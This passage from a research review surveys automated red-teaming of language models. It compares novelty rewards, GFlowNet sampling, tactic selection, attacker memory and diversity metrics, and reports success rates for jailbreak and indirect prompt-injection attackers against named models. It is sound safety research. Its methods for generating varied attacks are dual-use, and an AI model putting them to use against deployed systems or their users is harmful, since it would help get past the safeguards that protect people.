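The drawback is that the weight may need tuning for each model or task, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Zhao and colleagues ran into this when they replaced the whole-history comparison with the 16 nearest neighbours but kept the same weights, and the success rate fell from 69% to 48%. With default weights, curiosity-driven red teaming also lost much of its success against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, though its attacks stayed varied, because novelty is the easier reward to earn when successes are rare.

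Their system, DiveR-CT, replaces the fixed weight with a constraint. The tester sets a minimum for the judge's average score, such as 0.7, and the attacker maximises novelty subject to that minimum. In simplified form, the reward is

*R*(*x*) = *N*(*x*) + λ · (*S*(*x*) − 0.7)

The multiplier λ rises while the average score is below 0.7 and falls while it is above. Once the average passes this threshold, the attacker gains little by raising a score from 0.83 to 0.96. The average moved back and forth across the threshold. Zhao and colleagues believe the dips below it helped, because they let the attacker leave a familiar topic and come back with a new one.

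The table compares the two methods at similar success rates, with a small GPT-2 model as both attacker and target. Each row averages three runs. Higher numbers in the last two columns mean more variety. The wording score is one minus Self-BLEU.

| Method | Success | Variety of wording | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
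| DiveR-CT, minimum 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Curiosity | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, minimum 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Curiosity | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, minimum 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Most of the improvement over plain reinforcement learning comes from adding any novelty reward. DiveR-CT's clearest advantage over the curiosity reward is more varied wording at the highest success rate.

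When Zhao and colleagues kept the constraint but compared each attack with the whole history, average embedding distance rose from 0.39 to 0.41, while the variety of wording fell from 0.83 to 0.79. The attacker was then maximising this average distance, which can be high even if the attacks form a few tight clusters, provided the clusters are far apart.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

An attacker can learn to write varied attacks without a distance term. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used a training method called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, to train an attacker to write each attack with a probability proportional to that attack's reward. If the only two possible attacks have rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, the attacker should write the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Plain reinforcement learning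 would move towards writing only the first.

The reward is hard to define. Lee and colleagues raise the judge's score to the power 1/β and multiply it by a measure of how natural the prompt is. If two equally natural prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, the attacker should produce the first 1.5 times as often as the second at β = 1, and 58 times as often at β = 0.1, their main setting. A low β therefore brings back much of the narrowing, while a high β leads the attacker to produce too many attacks that don't work.

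A second stage of training makes this choice less critical. During the first stage, the system stores every prompt that scores above 0.7 and reads naturally enough. Lee and colleagues then take the attacker as it was before the first stage and train it to imitate the stored prompts. Memory is again a set of examples to follow, but a prompt that scored 0.99 has no more influence than one that scored 0.71.

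They trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, and tried the resulting prompts on other models without further training.

| Method | Success on Gemma-2b-it | Success on Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty reward | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 52.0% |

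The plain attacker wrote almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt worked on only one of ten other models. The two-stage attacker's success rate on its own target was 13 points lower, but its prompts worked at least 23% of the time on each of those ten models.

The attacker rewarded for novelty, which followed Hong and colleagues' design, failed completely. It also failed against Llama-2-7b-chat, where its prompts had an average embedding distance of 0.85 and none succeeded. The two-stage method reached a 62.7% success rate there with a distance of 0.68. Because the novelty attacker never found a successful prompt to build on, it could increase only the novelty reward out of its two rewards.

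This seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' own result of 196 successful prompts against the same Llama model. Much of the difference probably comes from the judges. All four examples in Hong and colleagues' main text are harmless questions, such as what a child can do for a parent. The target gave confused answers, which a toxicity classifier rated 51% to 94% likely to be toxic.

Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard because a hate-speech classifier had misled their attackers in the same way. Some prompts asked how to harm invented groups of people. The target refused, but the hate-speech classifier scored the exchanges as high as 0.96, compared with 0.02 or less from Llama Guard.

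Zhao and colleagues object that proportional sampling depends on its starting material and gives the attacker no incentive to look for new kinds of attack. In this case, the starting material included 3,003 harmful prompts from existing datasets. The novelty attacker started from the same prompts, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but the objection still applies to tactics that those prompts don't suggest. Proportional sampling remains in use. For example, *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) uses it and also trains its attacker on examples first.

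### Separate rewards for goals and style

A single distance score combines differences in topic with differences in tactic. Beutel and colleagues separated the two by first generating a long, varied list of goals, then training the attacker to reach each goal in several ways.

A language model writes each goal, such as getting a chatbot to announce that the user has won a car, along with a criterion for checking the reply. A judge model then answers yes or no to whether the reply meets the criterion, and its probability of "yes" serves as a reward. For harmful content, the language model converted requests by human red teamers into 5,000 training goals and 654 test goals.

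This made it possible to train an attacker for indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or other material that the target reads. No general classifier can judge such attacks. Adding a link to an answer, for example, is a failure only if the user did not want one.

The attacker receives a goal and an example attack. It writes its own version, learns whether that succeeded and whether it was too similar to earlier attempts, and tries again. It makes five attempts per goal in training and ten in testing. The reward is a product:

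*R* = success × similarity to the example × difference in style × brevity

The second factor applies only to the first attempt on a goal, and the third only to later ones. Rewarding similarity to the examples keeps the attacker from drifting to a single topic, because the examples already cover a wide range. Multiplying the factors makes the whole reward close to zero whenever success is, so a harmless question can't earn a high reward through novelty alone, as it could if the factors were added.

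To measure style, Beutel and colleagues remove the topic from each attack's embedding. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first for topic and the second for tactic. Attacks at (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) use the same tactic on different topics. Their cosine similarity is −0.28, so they look very different, but they become identical once the first number is removed. Real embeddings have no single number for topic, so the system finds the directions spanned by the example attacks in each training batch and subtracts the part of an attack's embedding that lies along them. The style reward is one minus the attack's highest similarity to any earlier attempt on the same goal.

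Memory therefore resets with every goal. The reward encourages the attacker to change tactics between attempts at the same goal, but the attacker could use the same sequence of tactics on every goal without losing any reward.

The table gives results for harmful content with GPT-4 Turbo as the target, averaged over ten attempts per goal. The ranges are the reported variation across three runs.

| Method | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
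|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 69% ± 42 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals, trained on single attempts | 89% ± 5 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals, trained on sequences | 86% ± 9 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Goals, sequences, style reward | 79% ± 13 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Limiting the diversity reward to style raised style diversity by 0.10 and lowered success by seven points. Because there were only three runs and their ranges overlapped, the true drop in success could be zero or considerably larger. Similarly, for prompt injection, style diversity rose from 0.50 to 0.62 and success fell from 42% to 35%. The curiosity baseline compared attacks only with the last ten batches, so its results may not apply to the original version, which keeps all past attacks in memory.

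A larger problem is that an attack counts as a success in the table whenever OpenAI's moderation tool flags the reply, whatever the goal was. By the goals' own criteria, the attacker trained on single attempts succeeded 15% of the time and those trained on sequences only 3%. The training reward averaged the moderation score with the result of the goal's own test, and the attackers learned to get replies flagged and mostly ignore the goal. This lost much of the variety built into the list of goals. Prompt injection avoided the problem because success was measured only by the goal's own test.

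### Exploring a large collection of tactics

An attacker can also explore without an explicit reward for distance by favouring options whose results are uncertain. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a public collection of 50,500 harmful queries and 13,311 jailbreak tactics gathered from the internet. Each instruction pairs one query with one tactic, giving about 672 million possible combinations. A language model, Mixtral 8x7B, turns the instruction into an attack. The baseline is an earlier system, WildTeaming, which chose combinations at random.

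Their system learns which combinations to try. On each turn it picks 500 combinations at random, and a small neural network estimates from their embeddings how likely each is to succeed. The network also calculates how uncertain each estimate is, based on how much it has learned from similar combinations. Thompson sampling then draws a random score for each combination from a bell curve centred on the estimate, with a width set by the uncertainty. The system tries the combination with the highest score and trains the network on the result.

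Suppose a familiar combination has an estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.02, while an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The unfamiliar one gets the higher draw about one time in six. If both standard deviations were a tenth as large, it would practically never get the higher draw. As with a novelty reward, the advantage of being unfamiliar shrinks as the system gains experience with similar combinations. But here a well-explored combination keeps its high estimate and can continue to get the higher draw.

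Zymet and colleagues therefore added a rule that bars a pair of query and tactic from reuse once it has succeeded. The rule covers only that exact pair, so the attacker can still try the same query with any of the other 13,310 tactics.

The tests covered two settings, one with wide uncertainty to encourage exploring and one with narrow uncertainty to encourage exploiting what already worked. Llama Guard 2 judged the 10,000 attempts in each run against Llama-3-70B.

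| | Random | Exploring | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.088 | 0.155 | 0.450 |
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Unique successful queries | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Unique successful tactics | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity of successful attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

(The 876 unique tactics under random selection may be a slip, since random draws from 13,311 tactics should have produced about 28 repeats in 876 successes.)

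The exploring version arguably improved more on random selection than the exploiting version did. It found 53% more distinct successful queries than random selection, and its attacks were hardly more alike. The exploiting version had almost three times as many successes as the exploring version, but it found 20% fewer distinct successful queries because it used each one 4.3 times on average, compared with 1.2 times.

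This can happen because the barring rule doesn't block variations on a successful attack. Once a query has worked, the network gives high estimates to the same query with other tactics and to similar queries, so the exploiting version can stay in the same area for thousands of turns. Its successes were concentrated in medical and health topics, although they covered about as many of the collection's harm categories as the exploring version's did.

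The narrowing began early against Llama-3-70B. Of the first 300 successful queries, 232 were unique for the exploiting version and 294 for the exploring version. The narrowing was more gradual against Mistral-7B. The average similarity between the exploiting version's successful queries rose from 0.147 in the first 500 successes to 0.332 in the last batch, while the exploring version's stayed near 0.15.

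The exploiting version is better when the number of attempts is fixed, because it produces more material for training a defender and more tactics. If people can review only a few hundred successes, the exploring version is better because it gives them a wider range of harmful requests to examine.

Putting more tactics in each instruction eased the trade-off. When each instruction combined a query with one tactic, an exploiting version tested on Llama-3.3-70B found 5,579 successes from 1,900 unique queries. With three tactics per instruction, it found 3,711 successes from 2,725 unique queries. Zymet and colleagues did not add an explicit novelty reward, so their study can't show whether one would have kept the exploiting version from narrowing to fewer queries.

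### Cheap ways to be different

A novelty reward increases with any difference that its measure detects, including differences that don't matter to a tester. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could easily raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text to its attacks. Their brevity factor cuts the reward for long attacks by up to half. They also judged shorter attacks more useful to discover, because ordinary users are more likely to encounter them.

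An attacker can also easily earn novelty reward by writing nonsense, since a random string of words resembles nothing in memory. DiveR-CT uses a gibberish classifier to make readability a second constraint alongside success, but this only partly solves the problem. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, some of the curiosity attacks contain words strung together with hyphens, and one of DiveR-CT's is a question about oddly shaped bread and chickens.

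Lee and colleagues measure a prompt's naturalness by the probability the original language model assigns to it. This measure discourages nonsense but also penalises longer or less common sentences. Two of their grammatical prompts, both rated highly toxic, received a much lower total reward than a short, plain one.

Rewording is harder to detect because the text remains sensible. Beutel and colleagues report that the curiosity baseline's attacks seemed diverse by their measures but looked fairly uniform to a human reader. Their own style measure can't fully prevent this, because tone and phrasing also affect what remains of the embedding after the topic is removed.

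Attacks can also end up off topic, no longer targeting the harm being tested. In Zymet and colleagues' system, a classifier checks each attack for this, and if the attack is off topic, the system chooses a new combination and writes another. The random baseline used the same check, so the check does not explain the difference between the system's results and the baseline's.

The judge's errors are the most awkward case, because an attack that exploits a new kind of error earns both the success reward and the novelty reward. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a second classifier not used in training. Plain reinforcement learning's success rate dropped sharply. DiveR-CT held up better than curiosity at all three levels of success, probably because its training gives it little incentive to maximize the first classifier's scores. The check can't reveal mistakes that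 both classifiers make.

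## How much of its past should a long-running attacker keep?

FLIRT begins every run from its seed prompts, and a novelty reward usually compares an attack only with others from the same run. Some attackers instead keep a memory across tasks or targets, which can grow for as long as testers use it. Its designers must decide what to store, how the attacker will retrieve it, and what to do with entries that no longer work.

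### What the memory holds

Suppose an attacker looking for false answers finds that a chatbot gives the wrong opening year for a small-town bridge. The attacker could store the question itself, or the tactic of asking for the dates of minor structures, which also applies to tunnels and town halls. It could also record that such questions produced errors in 12 of 20 attempts. If questions about famous bridges produced no errors, it could store a likely reason, such as that those dates appear often in the chatbot's training data.

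*AutoRedTeamer* describes a system with three memories. The long-term memory holds earlier test cases and the attacks the system chose for them. The metrics memory keeps each attack's success rate, how many queries it takes and how often the system has used it. The short-term memory lists the attacks already applied to the current case. For a new case, the system looks up earlier cases with similar embeddings and the attacks that worked on them. A language model then picks the next attack, taking the success rates into account.

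The system can also add to its stock of attacks. It started with four human-designed attacks, and a second agent read research papers and programmed eight more. This second agent reworked any new attack that succeeded less than 30% of the time in a first trial. That rule favours attacks that work on many requests over those that rarely work but succeed where nothing else does.

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) describes agents that build a library of tactics from scratch by attacking a model repeatedly, and combine the tactics in later attacks. According to *AutoRedTeamer*, building the library takes about 60,000 model calls. A tester can avoid this by loading a finished library. In *AutoRedTeamer*'s tests, attacks with the finished library succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests against Mixtral 8x7B, but on only 2% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both targets predate 2025, but the contrast shows that a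 large library can contain almost nothing that works on a particular model.

*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that write and run code. Its attacker stores only successful attempts, but it keeps a full record of each. Each entry contains the task, every tool the attacker used and why, the target's replies, the result, and the attacker's reflections on the attempt.

### What memory adds

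Several studies removed the attacker's memory and measured how much success fell. Besides AutoRedTeamer and RedCodeAgent, they include *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), which tested 150 harmful goals.

| Study | Success without memory | Success with memory | Cost without and with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoRedTeamer*, GPT-4o as target | 43% | 69% | 24 and 16 queries |
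| Guo and colleagues, OpenCodeInterpreter as target | 61.23% | 70.25% | not compared |
| Guo and colleagues, ReAct agent as target | 68.02% | 77.78% | not compared |
| *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* | 72.0% | 93.3% | 25.4 and 12.1 attempts per success |

Memory gave AutoRedTeamer a large gain of 26 points, but the language model's own judgement also guides its choice of attacks. The system succeeded only 12% of the time when it picked attacks at random. Letting the language model choose them without memory raised that rate by 31 points.

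In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection using an attacker with three levels of memory: a library of written strategies from earlier sets of tasks, a summary of recent experience on the current set, and a record of attempts at the current task. The library and summary together raised average success by 19.8 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and by 17.8 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6, across four targets not used to build the library. The attacker without them could still see its earlier attempts at the current task, so the gain came from experience with other tasks. The test set had only 21 tasks, so the gain amounts to about four more successes per target.

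AutoRedTeamer, Guo and colleagues, and Wang, Yin and colleagues all compare attackers' success with and without memory, but only AutoRedTeamer also compares cost. None compares the variety of attacks, so the gains could have come from repeating a few tactics that work.

### Finding the right entry

Guo and colleagues' attacker gives every stored success a score for the new task:

score = similarity of scenario + similarity of description − *ρ* × length

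Both similarities are cosines between embeddings, and the length is the number of steps the stored attack took. The attacker receives the three entries with the highest scores. In the main setting, *ρ* is 0.02. A ten-step attack with similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 scores 1.50. A three-step attack with similarities of 0.85 and 0.75 scores 1.54, so it ranks higher despite being slightly less relevant.

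At *ρ* = 1, length outweighs similarity almost completely, yet the success rate was 73.7%, compared with 70.1% at *ρ* = 0, and the average attack took 3.3 steps instead of 3.8. Similarity probably mattered little because the attacker kept a separate memory for each of 27 risk scenarios, so every entry already concerned the right kind of task.

In a more mixed memory, poor retrieval can waste most of what the attacker has stored. The attacker in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* succeeded 78.7% of the time when it drew entries at random, and 93.3% when it chose them using the context and each entry's record. Random retrieval took 26.0 attempts per success, about the same as having no memory.

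Relying only on past success causes a different problem. *LoopTrap* (2026) studies attacks that interfere with how an agent decides it has finished a task. Its attacker normally makes some exploratory choices and penalises repetition. When it always took the highest-rated strategy instead, it settled on one strategy within the first few episodes. Success fell by 6.1 points, because the attacker found no alternatives for tasks where that strategy failed. Copying past successes can cause the same narrowing within a single run.

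### When more entries stop helping

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RedAgent*, tested how many entries an attacker should keep in its long-term memory, which combines descriptions of tactics with records of past successes. GPT-3.5 was both the attacker and the target in this test. The paper describes limits of 0, 10, 25 and 50 entries, and its results also include a limit of one.

| Maximum entries | Success | Average queries |
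|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 6.05 |
| 1 | 52% | 4.63 |
| 10 | 76% | 3.57 |
| 25 | 92% | 4.65 |
| 50 | 72% | 3.53 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that more memory entries make the attacker more efficient, but that too many make it less effective. When memory grew from 25 to 50 entries, the attacker succeeded on about ten fewer of their 50 goals, which is a fairly large drop. The gain in efficiency is less certain, because the query average seems to include only successful attacks. With 50 entries, the attacker succeeded on 36 goals in an average of 3.53 queries. If those same goals took as many queries with 25 entries, the ten extra successes took about 8.7 queries each. The larger memory may therefore look more efficient only because the attacker failed on the harder goals.

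The drop at 50 entries also reflects the length of the prompt more than the size of the library. RedAgent puts every entry into the prompt rather than selecting some, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the text became too long for the model to process well. Attackers from 2026 can handle much longer prompts, so 25 entries is not a useful limit for them.

Labels helped RedAgent's attacker use the information in its prompt. When Xu and colleagues removed the labels for the harm category and the original request, the success rate stayed at 92%, but the average number of queries rose from 4.65 to 9. This test, like the one on capacity, measured only the success rate and the number of queries.

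Selective retrieval lets the library grow without making the prompt longer. In Wang and colleagues' system, choosing a few relevant strategies for each task shortened the attacker's input by 43% with Haiku and 61% with Sonnet. Success fell by 1.2 points with Haiku and rose by 7.5 with Sonnet.

Even with good retrieval, the benefit of extra entries can level off early. When Guo and colleagues gave their attacker one, three or five past successes, it succeeded 68.8%, 69.6% and 70.5% of the time. Loading 36 successes before the run didn't help. The attacker then succeeded 70.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% when it started with an empty memory.

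They also compared separate memories for the 27 scenarios with one memory shared by all of them. The shared memory did about two points worse on one target and two points better on the other. Most of the benefit of memory seems to have come from a few successes on closely related tasks, which an attacker can collect quickly when it has 30 similar tasks to work through. An attacker that meets each kind of task only once or twice would depend more on experience from other kinds of task.

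### Learning from failed attempts

An attacker can also learn from a failed attack if it receives an explanation of the failure. Using failed attacks as examples, by contrast, worked poorly in FERRET. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* compares ways of producing these explanations. The targets were tool-using agents in simulated settings such as telecom services and customer records. After each failed attempt, a critic identified what had stopped the attack, and an attacker used this diagnosis to write the next attack.

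Attacks succeeded on 57.3% of tasks when a separate session of the same model wrote the diagnosis, and on 63.2% when the target's own session wrote it. Both versions had a diagnosis, so the 5.9-point difference measures only the value of a better-informed one.

The target's session contains details that an outside critic may not receive, including the reasoning behind its actions. Removing that reasoning before the diagnosis lowered later success by 6 to 17 points. But when the target's session also had to write the next attack, success fell to 46.2%, partly because refusals rose from 13.9% to 47.8% of tasks.

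Each diagnosis was used only in the task that produced it, so the study can't show whether lessons from failures are worth keeping for months. It also compares success and refusal, but not variety. Wang, Yin and colleagues carry lessons from failures into later tasks, but their test of the memory doesn't separate the effect of those lessons from that of the rest of the library.

### Does a larger library make attacks more varied?

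An attacker may use only a few tactics even when its library lists dozens. Xu and colleagues collected 45 tactics for RedAgent, but misrepresentation alone accounted for 58.7% of its successes against GPT-4. GPT-4 may have been unusually weak against misrepresentation, or RedAgent may have kept choosing that tactic because its memory was full of similar successes. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the count for an attacker without memory, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

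*AutoRedTeamer* includes some evidence on variety. In a plot of embeddings, its successful test cases spread more widely than those of PAIR, an attacker that refines one prompt at a time, but the two systems differ in much more than memory. AutoRedTeamer's choice of attacks also changed between the first and last tenth of the prompts, and some rarely used attacks became more common.

A tester who looked only at success rates would have little reason to want this variety. Against Llama 3.1 70B, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 82% of requests by choosing attacks for each one, while the best pair of attacks in its memory succeeded on 83% when applied to every request.

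*AutoRISE* reports a more direct measurement, from one run of 30 cycles in which an agent could add and adjust attack templates. Success against GPT-4.1 rose from 30% to between 67% and 75% at its peak, but the diversity score levelled off near 0.40 regardless of the size of the template library. About eight templates were active, and the same language model turned all of them into prompts with overlapping meanings, so new templates did not add new kinds of attack. A single run can't establish how general this is.

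How a library is organised may also matter. *TreeTeaming* (2026), which attacks models that take both images and text, arranges its strategies in a tree. Replacing the tree with an unstructured library lowered its success and the diversity of its strategies.

CART gives the most detailed account of how an attacker uses a fixed library. Zhang and colleagues pooled 49 runs against the same target, one for each pairing of seven attackers with seven judges. Of the library's 12 strategies, the attackers most often used grounded retrieval, which starts from an existing test case. They used most of the strategies for transforming text moderately often, and rarely used the two for tool-using agents because the target only produced text.

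Part of this imbalance was deliberate. CART's usual schedule uses grounded retrieval on every fourth test, or 25% of the time, whereas equal use would give each strategy about 8%. Tests with misleading or conflicting context had the highest failure rate and average risk score, even though another strategy was used more often.

Zhang and colleagues warn that an early success can also steer the search towards similar strategies. All 49 of their runs had memory, so the results can't show how much of the imbalance memory caused. The effect of past success is clearer in the choice of risk category. In CART's tests of tool-using agents, malicious tool registration dominated both the tests and the failures, because the system used more of its remaining budget on a weakness it had already found.

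### When the target changes

A memory entry becomes stale when an update to the target stops a stored attack from working, but the memory still lists it as a success. Stale entries can waste many tests. For each risk category, CART's estimate of the failure rate centres on (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *f* is the number of failures found in *n* tests. Suppose one category has 40 failures in 50 tests and another has 10 in 50, which gives estimates of 0.79 and 0.21. The developer then repairs the first weakness completely. If the old results stay in memory, the repaired category's estimate falls to 0.21 only after 142 more tests without a failure.

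A simple remedy is to gradually reduce the weight of old results. If each new test in a category reduced the weight of that category's earlier results by 5%, the estimate would reach 0.21 after 44 tests. The drawback is that rare successes lose weight too. If a tactic worked once, that success would count half as much after about 14 further tests.

Retrieval by similarity doesn't correct itself in this way. Guo and colleagues' score depends only on similarity and length, so an attack that has stopped working ranks as high as before. RedAgent's entries don't record which model they worked on, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them less useful across models. An updated target is in effect a different model, so an entry should record which version it worked on and when.

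Wang, Yin and colleagues narrow a strategy's scope after repeated failures, which keeps the entry but makes the attacker less likely to use it where it no longer works. Some evidence suggests that this kind of upkeep is worthwhile. When *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* turned off the process that updates entries over their lifetime, the success rate fell from 93.3% to 82.0%, and the number of attempts per success rose from 12.1 to 21.2.

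Deleting stale attacks also stops them from misleading the search, but it removes the quickest way to notice that a weakness has returned, which could happen when a developer retrains the model or replaces a safety filter. Suppose an attacker without the old example finds the weakness once in 200 attempts on average. A tester who kept the example can check for the weakness with a few queries, while one who deleted it has about a 61% chance of missing it in 100 new attempts.

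Old attacks take up little storage, so a tester can remove them from the attacker's prompt without deleting them. Zhang and colleagues suggest turning findings into regression cases, fixed tests that a developer reruns after each change to the model. These tests can reveal a returning weakness without influencing what the attacker tries next.

Passing the stored attacks is weaker evidence, because a repair may block their wording and little else. Samvelyan and colleagues trained a model on Rainbow Teaming's prompts, and it resisted nearly all the old attacks, but a new search still found many that worked.

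## How can one tell whether the attacks found are really different?

Judging by AutoRISE's diversity score, a library of attack templates can grow while the attacks it produces stay about as similar to one another as before. But red-teaming studies calculate such scores in several ways, and the same attacks can look varied or repetitive depending on the method.

| Measure | Calculation | What can fool it |
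|---|---|---|
| Unique prompts | Different prompts divided by all prompts | One changed word makes a prompt unique |
| Self-BLEU | Roughly, the share of each prompt's short word sequences that also occur in the other prompts, averaged over the set | Rewording; also rises with the size of the set |
| Word n-gram distance | For two prompts, 1 minus (shared *n*-word sequences divided by all different sequences in either), averaged over pairs | Rewording; often close to its maximum |
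| Average embedding distance | 1 minus the cosine for two prompts, averaged over pairs | Topic and length; a few tight clusters that lie far apart |
| Vendi score | exp(−Σ *λ* ln *λ*), where the *λ*s are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities divided by the number of prompts | Any difference that the similarity measure misses |
| Filled cells | Cells with at least one attack divided by all cells | Near-copies under different labels |
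| Entropy over families | −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each family's share | Coarse or wrong labels; near-copies within a family |

Researchers still use Self-BLEU partly to match earlier red-teaming studies. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses one minus Self-BLEU as its main diversity score for this reason, alongside two embedding measures. An earlier paper on the same system, *PersonaTeaming* (2025), explains the idea behind one of these measures, which subtracts the embedding of the seed prompt from the embedding of the successful attack derived from it, then averages the distances between these differences. Two attacks that change different seeds in the same way should therefore be close together on this measure, even if their topics are very different.

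*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced a score, adapted from ecology, that gives the effective number of different items in a set. Ten prompts with no similarity to each other score 10, and ten identical prompts score 1. Average distance doesn't give such a count. If attacks with the same tactic counted as identical and all others as completely different, ten attacks, two from each of five tactics, would have an average distance of 0.89 and a Vendi score of 5. Ten attacks from ten tactics would raise the average distance only to 1.00 but double the Vendi score to 10.

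The choice of diversity metric can change how much more diverse one method's attacks appear than another's. At the highest success rate that Zhao and colleagues compared, DiveR-CT's average embedding distance was only 5% higher than that of the curiosity reward, but its result on their version of the Vendi score was 45% higher (0.110 against 0.076).

There are also several ways to summarise family labels. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an engine for attacking AI agents, labels each confirmed vulnerability by its consequence, the injection method and where the attack entered. For each of these three types of label, it reports normalised entropy (entropy divided by its maximum) and the Gini–Simpson index (the chance that two vulnerabilities picked at random have different labels). Suppose there are ten labels. In one set of failures, two labels cover half each. In another, one label covers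 70% and the other nine share the rest equally. The Gini–Simpson index is 0.50 for both sets, but normalised entropy is 0.30 for the first and 0.55 for the second, because entropy gives more weight to rare labels.

### One example, three answers

Suppose two attackers each write ten attacks that make the same request about fraud. The first uses only fictional framing but rewrites the whole text every time. The second uses five tactics twice each and copies the request word for word each time.

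Every attack has 32 words and therefore 30 three-word sequences. Two attacks by the first attacker share two of these sequences, so their distance is 1 − 2/58, or 0.97. Two attacks by the second attacker share 18, so their distance is 1 − 18/42, or 0.57.

Suppose the embeddings of any two of the first attacker's texts are 0.20 apart. The second attacker's are 0.04 apart if the texts use the same tactic and 0.22 apart if they don't. Of its 45 pairs of texts, 5 use the same tactic and 40 use different ones, so the average distance is also 0.20.

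| Measure | Ten rewordings of one tactic | Ten attacks from five tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word distance | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of families | 1 | 5 |

The rewordings are much more varied than the five tactics when measured by wording, while embeddings show no difference. The five tactics are much more varied when measured by the effective number of families, which is *e* to the power of the entropy. Counting unique prompts wouldn't distinguish the two sets, because all 20 prompts are unique.

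The Vendi score calculated from these embeddings is higher for the rewordings (2.4) than for the five tactics (2.2), because ten evenly spaced texts score slightly higher than five close pairs. With a similarity measure that responded only to tactics, the scores would be 1 and 5. The choice of similarity measure therefore matters more here than the choice of formula.

### Longer attacks and familiar openings

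Tava's two studies of attack diversity retention (ADR) provide the most thorough check of a diversity measure in red teaming. ADR is the share of the untrained attacker's embedding distance that remains after training.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, longer attacks were closer together even before training. Pairs in the shortest third were 0.24 to 0.26 apart on average, and pairs in the longest third were 0.20 to 0.21 apart. During training, the attacks grew from a little over 200 characters to 410, 258 and 431 in the three runs, so some of the fall in ADR could have come from length alone.

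Tava sorted the pairs into three bands by length, compared trained and untrained attacks within each band, and averaged the results, weighting the bands by the untrained attacker's mix of lengths. This raised the final ADR by 0.07 to 0.09, from 0.61–0.63 to 0.68–0.72. By this estimate, length would explain roughly a fifth to a quarter of the decline.

The evidence for that estimate is thin. In two of the runs, at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs were in the longest band by the middle of training. This band has no upper limit, so the comparison was still between longer and shorter attacks. The remaining run is more convincing because its attacks grew only 16% longer, yet its ADR fell as much as in the other two.

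In the follow-up study, Tava adjusted for length again. In the version that trained both attacker and defender, the adjustment raised ADR from 0.55 to 0.68. But when the same attacker wrote a new set of attacks, the adjustment raised ADR only from 0.52 to 0.54. In the version with half the learning rate, it removed about half of the apparent decline. Length clearly matters, but these figures don't show exactly how much.

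In the follow-up, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same behaviour fell from 0.211 at the start to 0.109 at iteration 24 when both models were trained, and to 0.108 with a frozen defender. But the three-word distance, which measures wording, began at 0.95 and stayed within 4% of that value in every version.

This isn't evidence that variety survived, because three-word distance could hardly have fallen. If two 52-word attacks begin with the same four words and have nothing else in common, they share two of their 98 three-word sequences, and their distance is 0.98. An attacker can therefore open nearly every attack the same way, as Tava's did by the end, with little effect on the score.

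A count of near-duplicates can also miss similarities between attacks. In the first study, Tava counted two attacks as near-duplicates if the cosine between their embeddings was above 0.95. The share of near-duplicates rose from at most 5% to between 13% and 21%, so most attacks still counted as distinct even though the overall spread had fallen by more than a third. Paraphrases of one template can easily stay below such a cutoff.

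In one run, family labels even indicated more diversity while the distances between attacks indicated less. The sum of the squared family shares fell from 0.400 to 0.277, so the effective number of families rose from 2.5 to 3.6. Over the same period, the average distance between attacks of the same family on the same behaviour fell from 0.208 to 0.130. The attacker used its tactics more evenly but varied each one less. That mix might be enough for a developer who wants to know which tactics work, but it would be less useful to someone collecting training data for a defender.

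The choice of which pairs of attacks to average also matters. By iteration 24 of the version that trained both models, attacks on different behaviours were only 0.136 apart, compared with 0.109 for attacks on the same behaviour. The attacker was mostly reusing one pattern and changing the request. Averaging over all pairs would have mixed that repetition with any variety that came from the list of behaviours.

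Tava used a single encoder (a model that turns text into embeddings) both to measure distances and to assign family labels, so the labels and distances are not independent evidence. Shelar and Desell avoided part of this problem by grouping prompts with one encoder and measuring the diversity of the top prompts with another. Raw scores are rarely safe to compare between papers. For example, Shelar and Desell halved the usual distance, so 0.2 in their study corresponds to 0.4 in Tava's.

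### A fair comparison

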